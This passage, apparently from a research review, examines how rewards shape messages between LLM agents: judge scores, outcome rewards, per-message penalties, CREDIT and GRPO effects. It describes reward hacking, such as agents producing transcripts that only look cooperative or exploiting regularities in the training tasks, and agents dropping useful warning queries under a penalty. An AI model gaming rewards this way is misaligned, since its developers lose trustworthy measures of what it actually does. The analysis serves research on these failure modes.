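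These results make the test of removing the judge harder to interpret. If agents stop sending messages under an outcome reward and perform just as well, the messages may still have been useful. The agents may have learned to rely on a regularity in the training tasks instead, so that performance drops only when the tasks change. An experiment that compares two rewards should therefore also test the trained teams on tasks where such regularities don't hold.

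Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, changes how the optimiser scores a prompt. It builds variants of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve all of them. CREDIT counts a query in a prompt's favour only if, in every variant, the team does better with the query than with the best alternative, after subtracting the query's penalties. With prompts chosen this way, the agents kept querying when the pattern changed. Muse and Opus completed all the steps almost perfectly, but the three smaller models still had trouble using the warnings. The method requires a designer who can build the variants and rerun each case with and without the query.

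### Charging for messages

The most direct remedy is to penalize messages. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) reward teams for quality, speed and compliance with rules, and subtract a penalty for redundant turns, overlong messages and conflicts that reopen settled decisions. On 150 writing tasks, teams with the full reward averaged 8.3 turns and scored 98.7% for structure and style. Without the penalty, teams averaged 10.6 turns and scored 96.1%.

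The penalty seems to have removed about two turns per task without lowering quality, but it is less clear what those turns contained. Qiu and colleagues don't name the underlying model or define how the system recognises a redundant turn, and they didn't check whether any useful confirmations disappeared. A score for structure and style also might not fall when a fact is lost.

*Agent-GSPO* (2025) uses a simpler version, which subtracts a penalty for message length from the reward for success. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) makes agents bid for the right to send a message according to its predicted value, and finds that they learn to stay silent at times. Neither method requires judging whether a particular message is empty, because every message must be valuable enough to justify its penalty or bid.

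The penalty on messages also applies to confirmations. Suppose success is worth 1 and a confirmation raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the penalty for sending it is above 0.01, the team earns more reward on average by leaving it out. Leaving it out may be sensible if the penalty reflects the real cost of the tokens. If the developer chose the penalty only to discourage chatter, training will remove some messages that were worth sending.

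In Malenfant's game, a penalty on queries reduced useful communication. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.40 per query, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its queries from 100% to 13.3%, and its teams' success fell from 93.3% to zero. This was reasonable under the game's scoring, because a pair scores higher by skipping the queries when the penalty is above 0.30. The agents were responding to the stated penalty and were not trained on it, but training on such a reward would push in the same direction.

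Group Relative Policy Optimization can magnify the effect of a small penalty on messages, for the same reason that it magnifies a judge's small preference. If eight runs all fail and the penalty is 0.01 per message, four runs with six messages each score −0.06 and four with two messages each score −0.02. Their advantages are −1 and +1. If half the runs of each kind instead succeed and earn 1 point, the gap in average advantage between the two kinds shrinks from 2 to about 0.08. On tasks that are too hard for the team, the penalty would mainly teach the agents to send fewer messages while still failing, when they might have needed to communicate more.

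*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared ways of shortening the messages agents pass to each other and found that generic shortening can remove information the task needs. Sending only a conclusion left out too much when the receiver didn't know the background. The paper's protocol, which separates an agent's private work from what it must make public, used 38.7% fewer tokens on average while keeping or improving performance. The protocol required no training, so at least some of the excess text in these systems came from their design and not from a reward.

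A milder penalty applies only between messages that work about equally well. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains models in repeated picture-identification games to prefer the shorter of two similarly successful messages, and the models communicate more efficiently with people over time. This kind of penalty should preserve a message whose absence causes visible failures.

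### What each reward still pays for

None of these studies counted empty courtesies before and after training, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each reward works.

| Reward | What it can pay for without coordination | Likely effect on a harmless thank-you |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's coordination score | A transcript that looks cooperative | More frequent, if the judge likes courtesy |
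| Shared result | One agent solving the task while the other idles, or a shortcut that works only on the training tasks | None on average |
| Result plus influence (Dr. MAMR) | A message that changes the partner's next step without improving it | Possibly more frequent, because thanks prompt a reply |
| Result compared with the agent missing | Empty messages from an agent that also sends useful ones | None on average |
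| Lower team surprisal (CoSIR) | A fact that the partner ignores or a question that nobody answers | None on average |
| Gain from a query in every variant (CREDIT) | A query that helps only in the variants the designer built | Untested; the game's notes contain only warnings |
| Result minus a charge per message | One agent doing all the work in silence | Less frequent |

Only the message penalty directly discourages empty messages, but it also discourages useful ones that rarely matter. Suppose a confirmation prevents a failure in one run out of fifty. If otherwise successful runs are compared in groups of eight, four with the confirmation and four without, the missing confirmation would cause a visible failure in only about 8% of groups. In the other groups, the runs without it would look equally good and receive a smaller penalty, even if the penalty were based only on comparisons between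 runs with the same result.
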